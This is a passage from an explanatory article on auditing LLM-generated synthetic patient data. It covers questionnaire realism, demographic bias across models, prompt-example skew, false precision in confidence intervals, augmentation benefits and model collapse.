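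### Studies that found a good fit

Some researchers have reached more favorable conclusions with other tests. Keough cites a 2026 study by Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza, who generated answers to the PHQ-9, the PHQ-8 and an anxiety questionnaire. The answers had high internal consistency, meaning that a patient who scored high on one question tended to score high on the others. They also fitted the structure psychologists expect, in which answers largely reflect an underlying level of illness.

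Simulated patients can have these merits and still vary too little. If every mild patient answers mostly 1 and every severe patient mostly 3, answers to the different questions rise and fall together almost perfectly. Internal consistency would then be higher than in real data, because real patients have symptoms that don't match their overall severity.

Keough fitted a similar one-factor model within each group of simulated patients. The average error was 0.042 for the real survey and 0.093 to 0.125 for the simulated groups. A common limit is 0.08. Nine of 12 groups met that limit for Gemini-3-Flash and for GLM-4.7, but none did for the other two language models. A second estimation method reduced those counts to six and four, respectively. A good fit in one study may therefore be genuine but not carry over to another language model.

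Moell and Sand Aronsson (2025) found that ordinary machine-learning models could learn the link between a simulated patient's written self-report and the questionnaire score it was based on. They recommend such data for building prototypes, but do not claim that the result holds for text written by real patients.

### How to repeat the test

An auditor needs the answers to individual questions, not just total scores, from both the simulated patients and a suitable group of real people. For the PHQ-9 in American adults, NHANES data are free to download. The procedure below follows *The Average Patient* and starts with Keough's population comparison.

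1. Compare the totals with those of the reference population, including the share in each severity band and the share at 10 or above. Repeat this for each demographic group that matters to the intended use.
2. Sort both sets of patients by exact total. Drop any total with fewer than five real respondents, and report how many simulated patients remain.
3. At each total with at least eight patients of each kind, calculate the average difference between pairs, as in the invented example. Divide the real figure by the simulated one. A result of 4 means that real patients are four times as varied.
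4. At the same totals, compare how often each group answers "not at all" and how many patients report every symptom. These figures are the easiest to explain to a clinician.
5. Subtract the group's average answer at each total from every patient's answer, and calculate the correlations between what remains. Step 3 cannot replace this, because it treats each question separately, so data with the right variety but unrelated symptoms would pass.
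6. Run steps 3 to 5 on two samples of real people as well. A classifier that tried to tell two real samples apart scored 0.49 to 0.56 in the paper's checks, where 0.5 is guessing, so a simulated dataset that scores 0.55 is doing about as well as real data can.

If the simulator has to play the same patient more than once, the auditor should also repeat identical prompts and report how often the severity category changes. Keough used 30 repetitions. The provenance record should give the exact model version and sampling settings, because two of the four model versions in Keough's study were no longer available eight months later.

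## Testing for demographic bias

A test for demographic bias compares the distribution of sex, race or age among the synthetic patients with a target, which testers have to choose first, based on how the data will be used. The target can be the same proportions as among real patients, equal numbers from each group, or extra records for groups with too few real ones.

In the United States, about 89.3% of lupus patients are women and 10.7% are men. A hospital that wants to estimate how many men will attend its lupus clinic needs data with the real proportions. If the data had equal numbers of men and women, the estimate would be nearly five times the true number.

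If a developer trains a diagnostic tool on 1,000 lupus patients with the real shares of men and women, only 107 will be men, which may be too few for the tool to learn how the disease looks in men. Adding male patients can help, but if they all have lupus, the tool will overestimate how likely a man is to have it. The developer must therefore also add men without lupus or correct the predictions afterwards.

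Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, say that simulated teaching cases should portray prevalence accurately if doctors are to practise equitable medicine. This rule is sound for a large bank of cases, but a student who sees only five lupus cases, drawn at the real rate, has a 57% chance of seeing no men with the disease. A teacher could reasonably include one on purpose and tell the students how unusual male cases are.

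The real shares also vary by country and hospital. Most of the studies below use US figures, which would be the wrong target for a hospital in Norway or Japan.

### Head counts in seven open models

In a test published in 2025, researchers had seven openly available models write 140,000 patient records. Each model wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, using ten prompts 100 times each. The researchers then calculated the representation gap, which is a group's share of the generated records minus its share of real patients with the disease. Men made up 95.7% of the hypertension patients that Llama 2-13B generated, compared with 52.2% of real hypertension patients, a gap of 43.5 percentage points.

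The larger models wrote fuller records but generally had larger gaps. In the table below, the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last column shows the average absolute gap in the male share across the 17 diseases with published figures, excluding records that state no sex. The researchers did not calculate these averages.

| Model | Records stating both sex and race | Average gap (points) |
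|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 63% | 13 |
| Qwen-7B | 91% | 29 |
| Qwen-14B | 89% | 33 |
| Llama 2-7B | 93% | 26 |
| Llama 2-13B | 93% | 32 |
| Yi-6B | 77% | 21 |
| Yi-34B | 97% | 28 |

Within each family, the average gap grew with model size, although Yi-34B, by far the largest model, had a smaller average gap than either mid-sized model. The researchers describe a trade-off between performance and bias but acknowledge that the trend for sex was not statistically significant. Seven models from three families are too few to establish that size itself causes the larger gaps.

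Counting records with no stated sex in the total can hide bias. When Llama 2-13B generated HIV patients, 78.9% were men, 0.3% were women, and the rest had no stated sex. The published gap for men is −2.2 points, which looks almost accurate. But among the records that state a sex, 99.6% are men, compared with 81.1% in reality, so men are overrepresented by 18.5 points. An auditor should report missing entries separately and calculate the shares from the remaining records.

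For conditions that mostly affect women, such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, the larger models made nearly all the synthetic patients women. The models usually made most patients men when the real split is close to even. Bacterial pneumonia, for example, affects men and women about equally, but the largest model in each family made 92% to 98% of the patients men. NHS England's penicillin allergy data had a similar error.

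The models' errors on race were less predictable. Black patients made up 14.7% of people with hypertension in the US figures, 1.1% in Yi-6B's records and 77.2% in those of Yi-34B, a model from the same company. All seven models generated too few Hispanic patients, by an average of 11.9 percentage points. The average gap for Asian patients was only −0.8 points, with large errors in both directions, though the researchers also describe this group as under-represented.

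Averaging over diseases can hide errors of this kind because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Qwen-14B's share of Black patients differed from the real share by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. Yet Black patients made up 92.6% of its cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, compared with 33.2% in reality. They made up only 6.1% of its syphilis cases, compared with 38.0% in reality. A report should therefore give the gap for each disease, or at least average the absolute values of the gaps.

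### Two meanings of "statistical parity difference"

The study of seven models calls the representation gap "statistical parity difference". In fairness research, that term normally means the difference between two groups in how often an outcome occurs:

SPD = P(y = 1 | group A) − P(y = 1 | group B)

Here y = 1 means that a person has the outcome, such as a diagnosis. The two measures can disagree, as in the invented haemoglobin example from the first section. Women made up half of both the real and the synthetic patients, so the representation gap was zero. Among the real patients, 32% of women and 8% of men had low haemoglobin, a statistical parity difference of 24 percentage points. In the synthetic data, both rates were 20%, so the difference was zero.

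The synthetic table meets the usual fairness standard perfectly, but a real medical difference is missing from it. A difference of zero between groups is a sensible target when the outcome is something people should receive equally, such as pain relief for the same injury. For a diagnosis or a laboratory value, the target should normally be the difference found among real patients, unless that difference results from biased care. Readers should check which formula a paper on synthetic data uses for "statistical parity difference".

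### From GPT-4 to newer models

Llama 2 and the other models in that test are several generations old, as is GPT-4, which Zack and colleagues had tested earlier in much the same way. They asked it for 1,000 short case descriptions of each of 18 conditions and compared the patients' demographics with US figures. The patient was Black in 97% of the sarcoidosis cases and a Black woman in 81%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024). Changing the temperature setting made little difference.

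Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering. They counted a representation gap of more than 20 points as significant and also applied that threshold to the published GPT-4 results.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
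| Median gap for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions with a large racial gap | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a large gap in sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer models were clearly no better than GPT-4 on race and about the same on sex. The median gap for women was −27 points for o3-mini and −23 points for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is imperfect because Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models. But they specified a US population in their prompts, which should have brought the results closer to the US figures. The case descriptions shared few words with one another, so a check for duplicate text would not have revealed how similar the patients were.

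The researchers read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, in which the model chose demographics on the grounds that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving figures. This may explain much of the error, because a group at higher risk of a disease can still be a minority of the patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else. The group's share of patients is then (0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87), or 31%. A model that always chooses the group at highest risk would make that share 100%.

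Asking a model for realistic demographic shares doesn't reliably produce them. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign demographics according to US epidemiological distributions and to avoid stereotypes. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases. The racial shares differed significantly from the real ones for every model and every disease.

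The size of the errors is more informative than their statistical significance. Xing and Gouliev used the chi-square statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the racial groups. If 97 of 100 patients are Black and the expected number is 33, the statistic is about 185. The models' averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so errors of about that size were common. The ranking of the models is less dependable, because a group with a very small expected number can dominate the statistic. The ranking also varied by disease. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average but did worse than DeepSeek V3 on some diseases, such as hepatitis B.

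The models generated each patient in a separate request, which probably added to the error, as it did in the dice experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

None of these models is current, and newer ones may do better. A team can test a newer model with little effort by generating 200 patients with the disease it cares about and counting how many fall into each demographic group.

### Differences in what the records contain

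A dataset can have the right number of patients from each demographic group and still describe the groups differently. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) set the demographics in advance, so the number of patients in each group was correct by design. They combined two ages, two sexes, three ethnic descriptions and various diagnoses, drugs, risks and treatment histories to create 12,960 psychiatric patient profiles. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, then wrote four documents about each patient: an assessment, a letter, a referral and a care plan.

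The ethnic descriptions were "White British", "Afro-Caribbean" and "Afro-Caribbean, first generation". Each applied to a third of the patients, whose details were otherwise identical. The counts for Afro-Caribbean patients cover two of the three descriptions, so a fair comparison has to halve them:

| Word | White British | Afro-Caribbean, halved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marijuana", Llama | 25 | 595 | 24 |
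| "Cocaine", Llama | 259 | 929 | 3.6 |
| "Marijuana", Mistral | 26 | 39 | 1.5 |

Since nothing else in the prompts differed, the ethnic label must have caused the difference in Llama's records. The size of that difference is less certain. The figures are word counts, so "denies using cocaine" counts as much as "uses cocaine", and Llama sometimes repeated a passage two or three times. Llama also wrote "cannabis" more than three times as often as "marijuana", and the paper does not divide those mentions by ethnicity. Someone should read a sample of the passages and count patients instead of words.

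Such a dataset could do harm even though its demographic table is perfect. A tool trained on it might give more weight to drug use and less to other causes when a patient with psychosis is Black. Errors may also concern sex. The models sometimes recommended valproate, which can harm a fetus, for women of child-bearing age. A dataset can also err by removing a difference between groups, as when Keough's simulated questionnaires did not reproduce the higher depression scores of Black and Hispanic adults.

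An audit can use almost the same method. The auditor generates pairs of records from prompts that differ only in sex or ethnicity, then compares the diagnoses, drugs, tests and descriptions of behaviour. For existing notes, the pipeline by Poulett and colleagues includes a tool in which a language model changes the patient's gender and other models then look for differences between discharge summaries about men and women. A person should check some of the results, because the model that rewrites the notes may change more than the gender and the models that compare them may be biased.

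*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias* applies the same kind of swap to real notes.

One study made male and female versions of the notes on each of 50 patients with cardiovascular disease, then asked GPT-4o for possible diagnoses 100 times per version. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes a check that needs no prevalence figures. Clinicians write cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference, and the model has to assign a sex to the patient. If it assigns one sex much more often, that shows the model's default.

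### Skewed examples in the prompt

Sample records in a prompt bring their own demographic skew. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the output as a mixture of what the model would have written anyway and what the examples contain:

D_G ≈ (1 − α) D₀ + α Φ(D_P)

D_G is the distribution of the generated data, D₀ is the model's prior (its output without examples), and D_P is the distribution of the examples. Φ is whatever the model does to D_P, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the examples.

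Suppose a model makes 50% of patients women when given no examples, 20% of the examples are women, and the examples have a weight of 0.7. If the model otherwise copies the examples' shares faithfully, 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29% of the patients it generates will be women.

The formula also implies that examples with accurate demographics will not fully correct a biased model. If the prior is 5% women, 48% of the examples are women and the weight is still 0.7, only 35% of the generated patients will be women. To reach 48%, about 66% of the examples would have to be women. A team won't know the weight in advance, so it has to generate a batch, count the women in it, and adjust the proportion in the examples.

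Recasens and colleagues offer the formula as a way of thinking about the problem and do not estimate α. They measured how much the output changed as they varied the examples given to four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A group's share of the output rose roughly linearly with its share of the examples, and more steeply with 80 examples than with 20. More examples usually make synthetic data more realistic, but they also make it copy those examples' quirks more closely.

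The model also reproduced relationships between demographic traits and income from its examples. The researchers used census data to make high incomes more common among the women in the examples, and told the model to write equal numbers of men and women. Incomes rose in the women's generated records and hardly changed in the men's. In another test, the researchers raised incomes in the examples for Black women and White men and lowered them for White women and Black men. The model reproduced that pattern, which an auditor could have missed by comparing only women with men, or only Black people with White people. Anyone who supplies example records could use the same method to skew a dataset on purpose.

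Accuracy tests may not reveal demographic bias. In an experiment with public diabetes data, the researchers gave Mixtral-8x7B examples with far too many diabetic people in their twenties. A classifier trained on the model's output scored slightly higher on real people than one trained on output from unskewed examples (0.76 against 0.73). But the difference in predicted diabetes between people in their twenties and everyone else was only 20 points, compared with 27 for the classifier trained on output from unskewed examples and 29 for one trained on real data. An auditor who wanted the difference to be zero would have counted this as an improvement.

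### Which remedies help

Recasens and colleagues tried several ways to correct a skewed prompt. They balanced the number of examples from each group, removed examples until the outcome was equally common in each group, or told the model to balance the outcome. Each method helped in some cases, but none worked in every case.

With Qwen-70B, the instruction cut the difference between groups in the generated criminal-justice data from 72 points to 6, but a classifier trained on that data became less accurate (its score fell from 0.56 to 0.39). With Mixtral on the census data, the instruction left the difference at 27 points.

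Removing examples had a less obvious drawback. For Qwen-70B on the census data, it reduced the gap between groups in the rate of predicted high incomes from 12 points to 1, but increased the gap in the share of high earners the classifier correctly identified from 9 points to 36. A hospital equivalent would be a tool that flags equal shares of men and women but misses a much larger share of ill women than of ill men. An audit should therefore compare error rates between groups as well as rates of positive predictions.

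In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) tried to build fairness into the prompt for health data. They gave GPT-4o 200 records from MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital dataset, and told it which column was the sensitive attribute (race), which was the outcome (a hospital stay of more than four days) and how the other columns related to them. The share of Black patients rose from 18% in the real data to 49% in the synthetic data, although the prompt had asked for data that mirrored the examples, not a more even racial balance. In a study of how many Black patients the hospital treats, this would be a representation gap of 31 percentage points.

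The researchers trained classifiers on the real and synthetic data and tested both on real patients. The difference between Black and White patients in predicted long stays was 6.5 points with real training data and 0.1 with synthetic. With synthetic data, the classifier's ability to rank patients by risk also fell from 0.851 to 0.644, where 0.5 is guessing. Such a small difference between groups means little when the predictions are this weak, because a classifier that predicted a long stay for everyone would show no difference at all.

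The loss should not be attributed entirely to the fairness instructions, because another language-model method in the same comparison scored 0.639 without them. DECAF, a generative adversarial network designed for fairness, scored 0.816 with a difference of 1.2 points, a much better trade-off for anyone with enough records to train it. Nagesh and colleagues also report precision and recall far above those for real training data, which is incompatible with the low ranking score if all the figures come from the same test patients.

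It is simpler and more reliable to draw each patient's sex, age and ethnicity outside the model, as NHS England's pipeline does with allergies. The program needs a table giving the real share of each combination, such as Black women over 60. This controls how many patients are in each group, but it does not remove bias from the content of their records. *Almost Clinical* also fixed ethnicity in advance, and the content was still biased.

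Weighting is an option when the data already exist. In Llama 2-13B's hypertension records, 42 of the 1,000 patients are women, so each would have to count as about 11 to restore the real share. All conclusions about women would still depend on those 42 records. By a standard formula for the loss of precision, the whole weighted dataset would be about as precise as 175 equally weighted records. Generating more records of women takes little work and is usually better.

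### Auditing small subgroups

*Memisis* (Nagesh, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that includes subgroup checks in the generation process. Six conventional generators produce the synthetic records, while a language model plans the work and chooses which programs to run. One software agent checks fairness and can reject a dataset and have it generated again.

The demonstration used a public dataset on schizophrenia diagnosis. Each generator learned from 1,000 rows and produced 500. The researchers then measured how often a classifier wrongly diagnosed schizophrenia in each group. With the original data, the rate for Black patients was 2.9 times that for White patients. When the groups were divided by sex, Black men had 5.2 times the rate of White men, and Black women had 1.4 times the rate of White women. A comparison by race alone would have understated the disparity for men and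 overstated it for women.

The ratio for Black men ranged from 0.65 to 3.0 across the six synthetic datasets. The paper states that Black men had a higher rate than White men with every generator, but its table shows a lower rate with PATEGAN, where the ratio was 0.65. Whether a lower ratio is better depends on how the data will be used. Researchers who want to study misdiagnosis need data that preserve the disparity, and they would underestimate it with any of these datasets. A developer who wants to avoid misdiagnosis might prefer a lower ratio, provided the classifier still works.

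Many of the other ratios are probably noise. Hispanic men had a ratio of 0 in the original data and 2.1 with one generator, and Nagesh and colleagues question the reliability of the estimates for Asian and Hispanic patients. If a subgroup includes 30 people without schizophrenia and the classifier misdiagnoses two of them, the false positive rate is 6.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%. An automatic veto based on such figures would often reject good datasets and let bad ones through. Auditors should set a minimum subgroup size before they look at the results, and state the number of people behind each rate.

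### Whether synthetic data can help underserved groups

Some developers hope to use synthetic patients to make up for missing data on groups that medical research has neglected. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, warns that this promise may be false. The article gives the example of a dataset in which people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of participants but 15% of the population. A generator can quickly add synthetic records for this group, but it has to infer their health from the few real records available and from everyone else's.

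Baggio argues that filling a gap in the data with synthetic patients may be worse than leaving it open. The source data already reflect unequal treatment, and the generator may strengthen those patterns. The completed dataset then looks representative, so researchers have less reason to recruit the people who are missing. Those people also have no say in how the synthetic patients portray them.

One objection is that statisticians have long filled in missing values, which also means guessing about poorly represented people. Baggio replies that imputation fills small gaps in real participants' records, and that researchers have studied it for decades and routinely check whether their conclusions hold under a different method. Researchers have no comparable tradition of checking synthetic patients.

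Another objection is that nobody can know that a generator amplifies bias if nobody can see inside it. Baggio accepts this, but argues that the uncertainty is itself an ethical problem when the possible harm includes missed diagnoses. That is a good reason to demand tests before use, but a weaker reason to reject synthetic data altogether, because auditors can compare a model's output with real patients without seeing inside it. The studies above found large biases this way.

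But such comparisons require real patients from the group, and the argument is strongest where there are hardly any. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people includes 50 from deprived areas, and a generator trained on it turns them into 1,500. If 20% of the 50 have diabetes, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. Treating the 1,500 as real people would reduce it to 1.0 point. The synthetic patients add no new information about deprived areas, but they make the estimate look more than five times as precise as it is.

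Unlike the generators that Baggio mainly discusses, a language model can add knowledge from the medical literature. That could help if researchers have studied the group elsewhere. If they have not, the model will probably reproduce stereotypes or what is typical of other patients, and training later models on its output could increase the bias.

Oversampling can still be useful for a narrower purpose. When a classifier is trained on 9,950 people from one group and 50 from another, the 50 may have little effect on it, and extra synthetic records can give more weight to what those 50 have in common. To check whether this works, the developer should set aside real patients from the underserved group, train the classifier with and without the synthetic records, and compare its errors on those patients. Without enough real patients to run that test, the developer can't support a claim that the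 synthetic records helped.

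## Deciding what the generated data may be used for

Like Tornqvist and colleagues, Susser and colleagues recommend that synthetic data in most cases be judged by how well they serve a particular task. A practical way to do this is to ask what harm a wrong value could do and require more evidence when the possible harm is greater.

| Use | Evidence to demand | Who is hurt if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
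| Testing code | Valid formats and codes, plus missing and odd entries | Hospital staff, and patients if a fault reaches the live system |
| Teaching | A clinician's review of the cases, and demographic counts for the whole set | Students, and the patients they later misdiagnose |
| Adding to scarce training data | Better results on real patients than with the real records alone or with duplicates of them | Patients whom the added records misrepresent |
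| Training a clinical model on synthetic data alone | Tests on real patients from the place where the model will work, with results for each group | Every patient the model assesses |
| Evaluating a clinical model | A test set of real patients | Patients wherever someone relies on the score |
| Estimating a treatment effect or replacing a control group | Agreement with known effects from real trials, and a margin of error based on the number of real patients | Everyone who receives or is refused the treatment |

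The order reflects how likely someone is to notice an error before it affects patients, and how many patients it could affect. A programmer will notice immediately if a form rejects a valid date, but nobody can see that an invented control group recovered too slowly. The order is only rough, because software that calculates drug doses needs better test data than a prediction model used only within a research group. Commercial products must also meet regulators' requirements, which a later section covers.

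Planning a study is another fairly safe use. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* considers researchers who need patient data to calculate how many people to recruit, but whose data holder cannot release any. The holder can generate a large synthetic dataset that reproduces how the variables vary together, with 10,000 participants in the paper's example. If the data are wrong, the study will recruit too few people or too many. Using the same data to estimate how often the disease comes back would be much more dangerous.

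### Why more rows add no information about patients

Treating synthetic patients as real people makes an estimate look too precise, as the diabetes example in the previous section showed, so its confidence interval can easily miss the true value. Suppose a hospital has blood pressure readings for 100 patients, with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 136 to 144. If the hospital generates 10,000 synthetic patients from these 100, with the same mean and spread, an analysis that counts them as real gives a standard error of 0.2 and an interval from 139.6 to 140.4. If the true mean among all such patients is 143, the first interval contains it, but the second ends 2.6 below it.

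Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, give a correction for this false precision, which other statisticians had proposed earlier. For m synthetic rows from a generator trained on n real patients,

corrected standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + m/n)

The 1 accounts for the chance variation in drawing the synthetic rows. The m/n accounts for the error in the original sample, which the generator passes on to every row. In the example, √(1 + 10,000/100) is about 10, so the corrected standard error is 2.01, slightly larger than the 2 obtained from the 100 real patients. Generating a million rows would bring it closer to 2 but not below it. Without the correction, the analyst's "95%" interval would contain the true mean only about 15% of the time.

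The correction works only for simple statistical generators. Decruyenaere and colleagues drew samples of 5,000 people from US census data, generated 5,000 synthetic people from each, and checked how often the 95% interval contained the true mean age. With synthpop, the interval contained it 83.5% of the time before the correction and 95.0% after. With an untuned CTGAN, it did so 12% of the time before and 13% after. Deep-learning generators smooth their data to avoid copying individual records. This adds an error that shrinks only slowly as the real sample grows, and no formula yet corrects for it. The researchers did not test language models but expect them to have the same problem.

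If a language model generates patient records from only a description of the variables, there is no real sample size to put into the formula. A confidence interval calculated from those records shows only how precisely they estimate the model's own output, which may be far from any real population.

A narrower interval is therefore a poor reason to add more rows. In *Generative AI-augmented transcriptomic and microbiome analysis across inflammatory and fibrotic disease states* (2026), researchers added 20 synthetic samples per group to a small set of Crohn's disease data, partly because the intervals shrank as they added more. Intervals can shrink even when the samples resemble no patient. Generating several separate datasets is more useful than generating a single very large one. *Synthetic health data in Canada*, a scoping review, describes a study in which combining at least ten synthetic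 datasets made estimates noticeably more consistent, while enlarging the data brought little further benefit.

### Adding synthetic records to scarce training data

In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn against overlooking these limits. They define "synthetic trust" as unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data that arises when people assume the data preserve the clinical validity and demographic diversity of real populations. Their example is a dataset of 1,000 synthetic patients generated from ten Native Americans. There are again 100 synthetic rows for each real patient, so a naive confidence interval would be at least ten times too narrow. Ten people also cannot represent such a diverse population.

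The paper mainly covers tables generated from real records. It excludes text from language models on the grounds that the risks and remedies differ substantially, so applying its warning to such text is an inference. That inference is easy to defend for a table that a language model writes after learning from patient records, because the false precision arises in the same way, but it is less certain for clinical notes or simulated interviews. Fluent notes may well inspire just as much unwarranted confidence, but Koul and colleagues did not study that. One of their main safeguards, comparing the synthetic data with the original data, is also impossible when a model was prompted without any original data.

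One proposal is to measure whether trust in the synthetic data is justified, with example limits of a 10% divergence from the real distribution, a 5% drop in sensitivity for under-represented groups and a 1% risk of re-identification. It gives no reason for choosing these numbers. A 5% drop in sensitivity could be tolerable in a tool that suggests diet leaflets but unacceptable in one that detects sepsis, so developers need to set limits for their own task.

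Experiments with real test patients show that synthetic records can still help. In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026) drew 50 or 350 records from each of 13 large health datasets to imitate small studies. They fine-tuned language models on those records, then trained classifiers on the same records plus synthetic ones from the models. They tested the classifiers on 10,000 other real records from each dataset. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

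For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier, the added rows raised the AUC by an average of 0.076 with 50 real patients, a large improvement, and by 0.008 with 350. But for TabPFN, a newer classifier pretrained on many artificial tables, synthetic rows did not significantly change the AUC at either size. Duplicating real rows at random worked about as well as adding synthetic ones. Based on the paper's averages, TabPFN with no added rows would also beat boosted trees with synthetic rows, by about 0.02 with 50 patients. A developer with very few patients should therefore try a better classifier before generating any data. This would also take seconds, whereas a language model needed 12 hours.

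Duplicated rows contain no new information, so the benefit must come from how a classifier learns. Some algorithms perform badly on very small tables, and extra rows help them. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues did not report the duplication test for boosted trees, so it is unclear how much of the 0.076 came from the language models' medical knowledge. They also chose the number of synthetic rows using another 10,000 real records, which a team with only 50 patients would not have, although they report that cross-validation gave stable results too.

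Clinical text has shown similar gains. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), researchers used the language model Mistral to rephrase clinical notes and added the rephrased notes to the training data for a system that assigns diagnosis codes. On human-written notes, the system's F1 score for rare codes rose from 0.03 to 0.10, which is still poor on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rephrasing is also a mild form of synthesis, because each new note starts from a real patient's note.

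Adding more synthetic data does not keep improving results. *Can Large Language Models Imitate Human Speech for Clinical Assessment?* (2026) predicted cognitive test scores from speech, and the performance of its best method peaked at about five synthetic samples per patient. *Evaluating the utility of large language models* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generated the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder. It describes such data as amplifying patterns already present and adding no new clinical information. Training on the data will also amplify any patterns that are mistakes.

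Filters can remove some mistakes, but they must be tested too. *Clinical Assessment of Fine-Tuned Open-Source LLMs in Cardiology* generated about 50,000 synthetic records and kept the 12,661 that a classifier labeled as real. These made up 73% of the final dataset, and the other 4,658 records were real. The study did not measure the classifier's accuracy on separate data, so a synthetic record may have passed because it was realistic or because the classifier was inaccurate.

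Medical imaging has a longer record with this technique. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies and found that adding synthetic images to real ones improved the AUC by a median of 4.0%. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than those trained on real ones. The reviewers judged only 38% of the studies to have a low risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller.

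### Repeated training on synthetic records

Hospitals can train models on synthetic text without intending to. Software now drafts many clinical notes, which go into patients' records, and developers later use those records to train the next model. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens if this cycle repeats without human correction.

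The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on real clinical text and had it write a synthetic dataset. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model only on that dataset and had it write the next one. They repeated this for four generations after the first model. Because each generation started from a fresh copy, the damage had to come from the data and not from accumulated changes to the model. The texts included 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 790 general clinical notes and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the larger Qwen3-8B for the glaucoma notes.

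By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the synthetic X-ray reports had fallen from 12,078 different words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample that the researchers examined, and mostly common findings such as pneumonia remained. In the glaucoma notes, terms for types of the disease became 78.5% less frequent. The vocabulary of those notes grew from 11,195 words to 37,456 because the model added irrelevant words, so a check that counted different words would have recorded an improvement.

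In a separate experiment with synthetic chest X-ray images, the share of men rose from 53% to 70%, and the range of patients' ages narrowed towards 60.

Diagnostic reliability fell even when the model was given real images. He et al. trained successive generations of a report-writing model on 9,781 real chest X-rays, each time replacing the written reports with the previous generation's output. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the image showed a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Fewer than 1% of the final reports were unique. The results for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) are contradictory. In one analysis, the model detected 30% of cases at the end, down from 82%, while in another it reported the condition in 95% of all images.

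Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Part of the cause is chance. If a finding appears in one report in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 synthetic reports has a 37% chance of not containing it, in which case a model trained only on that batch cannot learn it. Language models also favour likely words, and the settings in these experiments excluded the least likely ones at every step, which probably sped up the loss. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that counters this by ignoring words the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

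He and colleagues also tried three remedies on GPT-2, usually with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The table gives the final model's perplexity on real reports, a measure of how badly it predicts their wording. The first model, trained on real reports, scored about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity after four generations |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
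| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with a quality filter | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

The researchers conclude that at least 50% to 75% of the data may have to be real. By this measure, the first 25% prevented nearly all the damage, but other measures support the researchers' caution. With 25% real data and no filter, the reports the model wrote used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data. In the image experiment, 25% real data did not reduce the error in patients' ages, while 75% reduced it from 10.3 years to 7.6. A small share of real data apparently helps a model handle real text more than it helps the model write varied text.

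The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favored unusual real reports. It raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, which is still very small. For images, filtered data with 25% real examples came close to the quality of unfiltered data with 50%. Adding more synthetic reports did not help. He and colleagues say it made the results worse, but the score of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference could be due to chance.

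No hospital is likely to train only on its own model's output for four generations, and doctors correct at least some drafts. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) treats repeated training on purely synthetic data as a limiting case and studies one to three rounds with up to 50% synthetic data as more practical. The experiments by He and colleagues therefore demonstrate a mechanism and do not predict how fast medical records will deteriorate. Their first generation is the most relevant to someone who generates a dataset only once. In that generation, the number of different medical terms in the general clinical notes fell 29%, from 656 to 464.

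### Why test sets should hold only real patients

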